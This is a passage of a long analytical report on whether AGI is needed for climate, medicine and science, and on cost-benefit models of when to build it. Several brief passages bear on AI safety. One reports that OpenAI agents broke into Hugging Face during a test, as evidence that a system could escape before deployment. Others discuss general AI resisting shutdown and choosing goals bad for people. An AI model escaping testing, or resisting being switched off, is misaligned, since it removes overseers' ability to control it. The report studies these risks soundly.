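However, cheaper technology can weaken political obstacles, which is the best reply to critics of Schmidt. While clean power was more expensive than coal, each country had a reason to let others bear the cost, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Once clean power is cheaper, a country gains by switching whatever the others do, so no treaty is needed. The IPCC found that the cost of solar power fell by 85 per cent between 2010 and 2019. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, mostly because households and businesses wanted to escape expensive grid electricity.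 If AI made clean steel cheaper than ordinary steel, steelmakers might switch just as readily.

But solar power became cheap partly through politics. German subsidies created a market in the 2000s, and Chinese factories, with state support, learned to produce panels in huge numbers. Much of the saving came from building more panels, and better computer designs can't replace that. Even cheap panels need a grid connection. So AI could make the politics of climate change easier, as long as governments and companies keep building.

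AI could make a useful but modest contribution to cutting emissions. The IEA calculated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI applications, such as software that runs buildings and factories more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035. It added that nothing yet under way would bring about such wide use. Nicholas Stern and colleagues were more hopeful, estimating in *Green and intelligent* (2025) that AI could cut emissions from electricity, cars, and meat and dairy by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or about 5 to 9 per cent of the world's 2019 emissions. Some of this saving depends on AI getting more people to buy products such as electric cars and meat substitutes, which is harder to predict than efficiency. Neither estimate requires AGI, and even the higher one leaves more than nine-tenths of emissions to be cut by other means.

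AI also uses energy. The IEA estimated that data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. It forecast that they would need about 945 by 2030, just under 3 per cent. Companies have greatly expanded their building plans since that forecast, so the total may be higher. Hansson writes that AI already uses 5 per cent of electricity in the United States and will use 15 per cent by 2028, but he gives no source. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that all American data centres, including those that don't run AI, used 4.4 per cent in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 per cent in 2028.

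Stern and colleagues expected data centres to add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions a year by 2035, less than their lowest estimate of the emissions AI could save. So electricity use alone is not a good reason to reject AI. But the comparison doesn't justify every data centre, because software that manages a power grid needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. A country could get most of the savings without joining the race to AGI.

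The larger harm from Schmidt's bet would come from waiting. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, and people emit about 40 billion tonnes a year. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by 0.45°C, so five more years at the present rate would add about 0.09°C. An AGI might later find a cheap way to take the gas out of the air, but even at $100 a tonne, well below the present price of removing it by machine, removing those five years of emissions would cost $20 trillion. Schmidt could answer that he wants AI as well as other measures, but then his argument would no longer depend on people failing, and AI would be one useful tool among many.

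### Unknown dangers and dangers from AI itself

The best general case for necessity is that AGI would be useful against any danger, including ones nobody has imagined, and not just these three. Nobody in 1900 foresaw nuclear weapons, and later inventions may be worse. People can only build a narrow tool, such as a telescope that looks for asteroids, for a danger they have already thought of. I. J. Good may have had something like this in mind when he wrote that human survival depended on an ultraintelligent machine.

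Ord's estimates support this argument. His figures for everything except AI total about 9 per cent a century, most of it from engineered pandemics and from dangers he doesn't name or barely describes. If AGI would end all of these risks and carried a one-off risk of 1 per cent, a delay with no other benefit would add more risk than it avoided after about 11 years. With Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for AI, that point would come after about 115 years. Someone who thinks AGI is fairly safe therefore has a reason to want it within decades, but little reason to race to get it a few months sooner.

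The argument is weakest where it assumes that AGI would end the other dangers. Many of them come from new technology, which AGI would help develop faster. If each major invention carries a small chance of disaster, making a century's worth of inventions in ten years would bring a century's worth of risk in those ten years, with less time to respond to each invention. AGI makes the world safer only if it advances protection faster than it advances threats. Better detection of new viruses would do this, but faster progress across all of biology might not. Some dangers also come from conflicts between people, and an AGI that belongs to one nuclear power may do little to reassure another.

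*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter in philosophy, criticises the general case for superintelligence, though it concedes that human-level AI would be valuable and might justify some risk. It argues that intelligence is not a single scale on which more is always better, since a bat and a chimpanzee, for example, have different abilities that suit different lives. Anyone who expects superintelligence to end poverty or global warming should therefore specify which abilities it would have and how they would help, which its advocates seldom do. A machine with every ability to the highest degree might solve anything, but nobody knows how to build one, and its answers might come too late. A more limited machine might lack the ability that the problem requires.

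The chapter then points out that many of the hardest problems require large numbers of self-interested people to change what they do. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and be cheap and fast enough to carry out. There may be no such solution for any intelligence to find. Finally, the chapter argues that a machine able to solve problems beyond human ability would need the freedom to set its own goals, and could then choose goals that are bad for people. If so, systems that are more useful in an emergency are also harder to keep aligned.

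The demand for a specific mechanism is fair, and it is why the cases above are worth examining one at a time. Requiring that everyone find a solution morally acceptable is too strict, because no vaccine campaign or climate law has ever met that standard. The doubts about whether AI can reach human level rest on work from 2024 and earlier, and AI systems have improved greatly since. The chapter also warns that the energy used in trying to reach that level could worsen climate change enough to cause extinction. This is hard to reconcile with the IEA's estimate that data centres will stay below 1.5 per cent of emissions from energy through 2035.

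The remaining version of the necessity claim concerns dangers that AI creates. If criminals or hostile states have AI that can break into computers or help design a virus, defenders may need AI that is at least as good. This can be a sound reason for a government to develop defensive AI once others have offensive AI. It doesn't follow that humanity needed AGI in the first place, since the danger would not exist if nobody had built the systems that cause it. The argument also doesn't justify everything the labs do. Defenders gain most when they have a new model before attackers do, which is a reason to give hospitals, software companies and vaccine makers early access and to delay general release until they have used it.

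## Measured results: what AI has done for science and medicine

The labs' most detailed forecast of what AGI could do for people is about medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI would let biologists and doctors make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, a definition he gave again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He pictures it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that would choose experiments and direct people or robots to carry them out.

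Amodei estimates that major discoveries, usually new tools for measuring or altering living things, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often, because they are limited mostly by talent. The same few people tend to make several of them, and many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them all at once.

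He expects a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one because slow experiments, a shortage of good data, the complexity of living things and the bureaucracy of clinical trials would hold back even a brilliant machine. He admits that these numbers are guesses. The five to ten years in his forecast start only when powerful AI exists, so nobody can yet say that it has failed. But AI has already produced enough results to show where extra intelligence helps most and how much of the benefit requires a general system.

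### Proteins, weather and a lung drug

AlphaFold succeeded before general chatbots became popular. In 2020 it entered a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, roughly as accurate as an experiment. In July 2021 DeepMind released predictions for almost every human protein. Decades of laboratory work had covered 17 per cent of the amino acids, or building blocks, in those proteins, and AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58 per cent. A 2024 version also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and drugs, and a related program, AlphaProteo, designs new proteins.

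Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) explains why predicting protein structures suited AI so well. Biologists had a huge, clean collection of known structures, the program only had to produce a shape, and scientists already had ways to check it. Cancer offers none of these advantages. It is more than 200 diseases, much of the data researchers need does not exist, and a treatment could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell. Knowing the shape of every protein would not explain why tumours spread.

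Weather forecasting is more like protein folding. DeepMind trained GraphCast on about 40 years of weather data, and in 2023 reported that it beat the leading conventional forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts started running its own AI model every day alongside its physics-based one. Forecasters can check these models' predictions within days. They still need physical models, because the AI models learned from a record that physical models helped to reconstruct, and they start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that a physical model helps to make.

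Drug design gives much slower feedback. One of the most advanced tests so far is of rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) describes how the company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein, TNIK, as the drug's target and then to design a molecule that blocks it. A first trial in 78 healthy people found no serious safety problem. The company then gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo, assigned at random, for 12 weeks. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, this trial mainly tested safety. Patients tolerated the drug, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

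The trial also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 mL, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 mL. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a change of about 80 mL is enough to matter to a patient. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, wrongly presents the 98.4 mL as a statistically significant improvement over the placebo, when it is the change within the group that took the drug. The gap between the two groups was 118.7 mL, but this figure is very uncertain because each group had only about 18 people. The trial's own report in Nature Medicine gives a 95 per cent range of 11 to 186 mL for the drug and −116 to 76 mL for the placebo, which roughly implies a gap of anywhere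 between about zero and 250 mL. Only a larger and longer trial can settle whether the drug works very well or hardly at all.

Rentosertib is therefore a promising result for narrow AI, but not yet a cure. Transformer reports that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market, although investors put more than $70 billion into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven’t yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

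### A proof by 10,000 agents

General systems have had their most striking success in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time.

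OpenAI says it can. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the proposed flow as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches along its axis. It shrinks as it speeds up, so its total energy stays finite. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 100 AI agents first spent 50 hours on a related problem. OpenAI then ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes, and they exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

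Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the Navier-Stokes problem as solved. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, was more sceptical, noting that OpenAI had announced the result on a call with reporters. OpenAI's own page links to a write-up and the Lean proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions, so mathematicians mainly have to check that those definitions match Clay's question. No independent expert had confirmed this when OpenAI announced the result, and Clay's rules require publication and two years of scrutiny before it awards a prize. OpenAI says it will not claim the money.

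Mint reports that the proof covers statements C and D in Clay's formulation, both of which allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Proving either statement would be enough for the prize, but it would leave open whether a fluid can break down in the same way without an outside force.

The Anthropic result from the same week is smaller, and there was less dispute about who had checked it. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University solved a related problem about the forced Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity under an outside force. They published proofs that a computer can check. Because two mathematicians produced this result, it is weaker evidence of what AI can do by itself. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours of what the two had achieved, and it acknowledges that they solved the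 Euler problem first. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that mathematicians were trading rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and that the company denied all the allegations.

If the proof holds up, it is strong evidence for Amodei's view that extra intelligence helps enormously where thinking is the main obstacle. But most of the limits on his list don't apply to mathematics, because nobody has to grow cells or recruit patients, and a computer can check the answer within a day. The proof is also unlikely to improve aircraft or weather forecasts by itself, since engineers already simulate fluids well enough without it.

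### The enzyme that Claude found

Anthropic's biology laboratory offers a closer test of the forecast. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* reported that its agents had found something unusual in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* (2026) reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme, and picked out 20 for closer study. An expert might have needed weeks or months to do this. One agent noticed a row of short repeated DNA sequences next to two genes, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Scientists chose the general direction of the search and carried out all the laboratory experiments.

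Nobody knows what the system does. Anthropic's first experiments suggest that it may be programmable, as CRISPR is, and Amodei told the UN Security Council that it might become a new way to edit genes. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the paper. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme at the centre of the system, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. It claims that Claude was the first to recognise that the repeats and a second, mysterious protein belong to the same system.

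A scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputes even that. He said in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Claude's new finding matched the team's work. Anthropic denies that the discovery came from his team. An independent auditor could test the two accounts by checking whether those conversations entered Claude's training data or were otherwise available to the agents.

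Claude may have found the system independently, but Amodei said that a team at Stanford had also independently described a comparable one. The agents clearly saved time on the search, but it is much less clear that the discovery would have taken decades without them. Researchers still need to find out what the system does, which requires slower laboratory work.

### Where the time goes in making a drug

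Biological research is slow partly because cells grow slowly. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty writes that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in almost every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Biologists often cannot predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium without trying it. Many of them hope to build a "virtual cell", a simulation that would replace such experiments, but they would first need far better measurements of real cells. McCarty also suggests two ways to speed up research that do not depend on AGI. Laboratories could replace the usual bacterium, *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes at best, with one that divides every 9.4 minutes, and cheaper DNA would let more people run more experiments.

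Trials in people take far longer. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the first human trial to approval in the decade to 2020. *TechBio 3.0* puts the usual time from choosing a target to choosing a drug candidate at three to five years. With the middle of that range, and an assumed year for animal safety tests, the average drug takes 15.5 years:

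| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| From target to drug candidate | 4.0 |
| Safety tests in animals | 1.0 |
| Phase 1: is it safe in people? | 2.3 |
| Phase 2: does it seem to help patients? | 3.6 |
| Phase 3: does it help in a large trial? | 3.3 |
| Regulators' review | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **15.5** |

Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from target to candidate with rentosertib, though no outsider has confirmed the figure. If every company could match that, total development time would fall to 13 years. An AGI that could do this stage instantly would reduce the total to 11.5 years, only 12 per cent less than with narrow AI.

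Removing a fraction *f* of the time a process takes makes it 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. Designing the candidate takes about 26 per cent of the original development time, so removing that stage would make drug development 1.35 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90 per cent of the time, which is impossible without drastically shorter trials.

Trials could be much shorter. Patients in the rentosertib trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, but phase 2 takes 3.6 years on average because companies also have to raise money, get permission, recruit patients and decide what to do next. AI could help with planning and paperwork, but institutions can also speed up trials without it. In 2020, a British trial called RECOVERY took about 100 days to show that a cheap steroid saved lives among patients with severe Covid.

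Amodei's best argument is that trials are slow because most drugs barely work. Trials of more effective drugs need fewer patients. A standard comparison needs about 16/*d*² patients in each group, where *d* is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal variation between patients. For a weak drug with a *d* of 0.2, that is about 400 patients per group, but for a drug four times as effective it is only 25. If AI designed much better drugs, companies could test them faster and regulators could decide on them more easily.

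But small trials can miss dangerous side effects. To be 95 per cent sure that a side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing it. A trial also needs at least five years to show that a cancer stays in remission for five years, however good the drug is. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist quoted by Transformer, points out that making a drug more likely to work doesn't speed up proving that it works. She and Amodei want quicker measures of success, such as a change in the blood that reliably predicts survival. AI could help find these, but researchers would have to check them against patients whose outcomes they already know. Where stored samples from old trials exist, using them would save years.

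AI could also increase the number of new drugs without speeding up the development of each one. In the same industry study, only 7.9 per cent of drugs that entered human trials won approval, and phase 2 was the biggest obstacle, with a success rate of 29 per cent. If better drug targets doubled that rate, about twice as many drugs would reach patients. With many more drugs in development at once, medicine could improve quickly after a delay of several years. This makes Amodei's forecast more plausible for diseases where treatments work quickly than for ageing, where results take decades.

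Some people think Amodei is too cautious. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ways a much smarter system might get around slow experiments. It could invent a faster, equally reliable test, run many rough tests in parallel, combine several tests and untangle the results, or build better equipment. In *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one commenter asks how anyone can be confident that the bottlenecks are unavoidable when AI could put more thought into a problem than our whole civilisation has. Others object that Amodei assumes AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans. He replies in a footnote that AI will keep improving but that factors other than intelligence will limit what it achieves.

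Bottlenecks can change, as the commenters say, but a new test must be checked against the old one before doctors can trust it, and reasoning alone cannot reveal a fact that nobody has measured. The commenters' argument also depends on systems far beyond human ability, the riskiest kind of AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic admit they do not yet know how to control. Predictions of faster cures depend more heavily on such systems.

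### Getting the benefits without AGI

In *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023), Karl von Wendt argues that people could get most of what they want from specialised AI. A program like AlphaFold does not need a model of the whole world that includes itself, so it has no reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Many such programs, working together and with people, could help cure diseases, run factories and invent new technology. He concedes that they would achieve less than an aligned superintelligence and might cost more to develop. But he thinks nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that a misaligned one would probably destroy everything it was meant to benefit.

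In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre instead treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow systems with one or two of these, with more care for those that have two. His chapter *Engineering the future* argues that medical researchers need powerful tools, not a million digital geniuses to replace them. He also thinks today's models have many uses that people have barely explored. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can still build AGI later if they learn how to do it safely, but may not be able to undo a disaster.

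People who die while waiting for a cure gain nothing from a slower approach to AI, and cancer alone kills more than 188,000 people a week. But Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her roughly a one-in-four chance of breast cancer, and Transformer quotes her as willing to "wait a little longer for a cure" if that allows people to approach AI more carefully.

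AlphaFold, GraphCast and rentosertib support the case for narrow AI, since none needed AGI. But general systems have overtaken specialised ones in some fields. In 2024 DeepMind's specialised mathematics programs reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into formal language. A year later, general models from DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary English. Specialised programs still do better where there is plenty of the right data, as with proteins and weather, and a general model can use them as tools. A ban on more capable general models would therefore set back mathematics more than weather forecasting.

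General systems may also find questions that nobody thought to ask. The agent that spotted the strange DNA repeats was not looking for them in particular, and a program trained only to sort known enzymes would probably have ignored them. This ability could be very valuable, given how long people took to see what CRISPR could do. That is a good argument for using general models in science. But Claude already had this ability in September 2026, so the enzyme discovery is no reason to train a more powerful system before biologists have tried the existing ones.

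Narrow AI isn't automatically safe either. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals set a drug-design program to favor toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Von Wendt accepts that people could misuse narrow systems, and that many of them connected together might start to behave like an AGI.

That possibility makes the line hard to enforce. GraphCast is clearly not an AGI, but 950 copies of Claude that divide up a research project and choose their own leads largely have all three of Aguirre's properties. A limit on computing power would separate the clearest cases, since DeepMind trained GraphCast in about four weeks on 32 chips, but the limit would become less effective as training became more efficient. Regulators could also restrict how companies use general models, for example by letting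 a company use a model to search for enzymes or plan a drug trial but not to train a more capable successor. Inspectors would then have to check how companies use their models, which is difficult, but they would not have to decide exactly where narrow AI ends and AGI begins.

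## Cost-benefit models: how much risk would the benefits justify?

Delaying AGI to make it safer could let people die of diseases it would have cured, but rushing it could kill everyone if it is hard to control. Nick Bostrom has weighed these dangers twice. In 2003 he concluded that safety matters far more than speed, but in 2026 he concluded that people alive today should often accept a large risk to get superintelligence soon. The two calculations differ mainly in whose lives they count.

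### The cost of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent case for hurrying. Stars are burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

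He then explained why this is not a reason to hurry. A delay loses a small part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, which is 1 per cent of that time. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should therefore choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed. Bostrom used *astronomical waste* to mean the loss from delay, but writers now often use it to mean the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term.

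This argument gives great weight to people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist or will exist anyway matter, so failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that this view gives more weight to speed, because people alive today can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

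### Surgery or Russian roulette?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs the benefits of superintelligence against its risks. Bostrom counts only people now alive, and leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. Not building it isn't safe either, he argues, since about 170,000 people die every day.

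His simplest model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). If *x* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

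(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. Slow clinical trials would hardly change this. If the treatments took 20 years to reach people, the ceiling would still be about 95 per cent.

A less generous assumption about the treatments changes it a great deal. If successful AI gave people 60 more years instead of 40, the ceiling would be 33 per cent. Bostrom also adds three refinements. He discounts future years, typically by 3 per cent a year, so that a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. He allows for diminishing returns, using studies of how people value longer lives, so that doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. And he supposes that life after AGI might be twice as good. His formulas then give these ceilings for a choice between now and never:

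| What counts | If success gives 1,400 years | If success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 33% |
| Years of life, discounted at 3% | 44% | 15% |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 35% | 11% |
| The same, if life is also twice as good | 61% | 47% |

Discounting more than halves the 97 per cent, because most of the 1,400 years are so far off that they get little weight. Bostrom has since stressed that the 97 per cent figure is a result about life expectancy, and that he doesn't mean such a risk is acceptable.

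### How long to wait

In reality people could also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model assumes that this research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before AGI, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

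(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Above that level, another year of research saves more expected life than the year's deaths cost. Below it, waiting costs more than it saves. With 40 years of life left before AGI and 1,400 after, the best waiting times are:

| Risk if launched now | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
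| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 5 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it quickly. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. Even then, under the formula, the best time to launch can come while the risk is still high. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time is after nine years, when the risk is still 32 per cent.

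One of Bostrom's inputs makes waiting look much worse than it is. He sets the yearly death rate at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, because the average person has 40 years left. But about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. The two rates differ because most deaths come late in life, whereas the model applies the same death rate every year. The real death rate is the relevant one for a decision about the next few years.

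If the risk starts at 20 per cent and research cuts it by 10 per cent a year, using the real death rate raises the best wait from eight months to about 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 6 per cent. The death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, and at 1 per cent a year the best wait would be nearly nine years. With Bostrom's death rate, the best wait would also be about 11 years if success gave people only 60 more years.

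A defender of speed could reply that AGI would improve life as well as lengthen it. If AGI made life twice as good and people discounted the future at 3 per cent, the best wait at the real death rate would fall to about two and a half years. Each of these answers follows from its assumptions, but the formula can't show which assumptions are true. Nobody has measured the present risk or how quickly research is reducing it, and the best wait depends heavily on both.

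### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's more detailed models drop the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. Once AGI exists, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, instead of studying only weaker systems. He therefore expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that. A pause of a few months or years just before full deployment would then improve safety more than the same pause earlier. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then deploy it slowly. In some of his scenarios, it is even best to speed up development. In one, AGI would normally take five years, and the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than that.

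He also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. In this model the risk has seven equally likely values, ranging from 1 to 99 per cent and averaging 50 per cent. A system's chance of failing a safety test equals its risk. Passing one such test at the start would lower the average estimate to about 20 per cent, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 80 per cent. The best plan is therefore to choose the launch date based on the test results instead of fixing it in advance. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result. OpenAI's release of Astra after its testers couldn't say whether it was safe is a reason to doubt that they would be.

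The advice also assumes that a finished AGI is fairly safe until someone deploys it, since in these models the whole risk of an AI catastrophe comes at deployment. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. If a system can escape during testing, part of the danger begins as soon as it is built.

Competition is another difficulty. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. He acknowledges that leads are now only a few months, and such a pause ends when a rival catches up. If every lab follows the first half of his advice, few will have enough of a lead to follow the second. A binding pause could last longer, but he fears it might push development into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban. He concludes that his analysis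 doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Why income matters less than longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should keep using an AI that speeds up economic growth but could cause human extinction. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. He chose both numbers for illustration.

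How much risk the benefits would justify depends on what a year of life is worth. American estimates put it at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. If another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and puts 1 per cent of all future life at risk, it is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the limit would be five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so in this case society should stop at once.

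As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. How fast this happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for the utility of consuming an amount *c*:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*).

Here *γ* measures the curvature, and Jones sets the constant *ū* so that a year of life today has the right value. When *γ* is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the best choices are:

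| Curvature (*γ*) | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

The large difference is easiest to explain when *γ* is 2. Utility is then 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. The average American has a utility of 6, and utility stays below 7 however rich a person becomes. Infinite wealth would therefore raise utility by only a sixth, which would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would supply part of that gain anyway, which reduces the maximum justified risk to 7 per cent in Jones's model. When *γ* is 1, utility has no upper limit, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and much of the economic literature uses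 values above 1.

Longer life doesn't run into this limit on how much extra income can add to a year's enjoyment, because a person who lives twice as long has twice as many years to enjoy. In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-off risk. When *γ* is 2 and AI only raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the figure rises to 29 per cent. His formulas give about 26 per cent for the longer lives without the extra growth. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units".

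The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on medical gains than on wealth. If narrow AI and ordinary research can deliver most of the gains in lifespan, AGI mainly adds income, and with *γ* at 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of about 5 per cent.

Jones also found that caring more about the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In a scenario where AI brings infinite wealth at once and *γ* is 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if the death rate halves. In his model, halving the death rate makes the population larger, because births continue at the same rate. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and most of this extra gain would disappear for someone who cares about the total number of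 good years.

The model leaves out safety research. Tom Houlden extended it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) so that a pause could make AI safer. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing. With the corrected code, he found that pauses were worthwhile in some cases.

A later paper by Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop AI. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's yearly output per head. In Jones's main case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years and spending could remove at most half of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8 per cent of national output a year. In most of the cases he tried, it was at least 1 per cent, or nearly $300 billion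 a year for the United States. The exceptions mostly combine a small risk with spending that does little to reduce it.

None of this requires concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. If a lab justifies taking risks by the number of lives AGI could save, it should, by the same reasoning, support spending on this scale to make AGI safe.

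### Who counts

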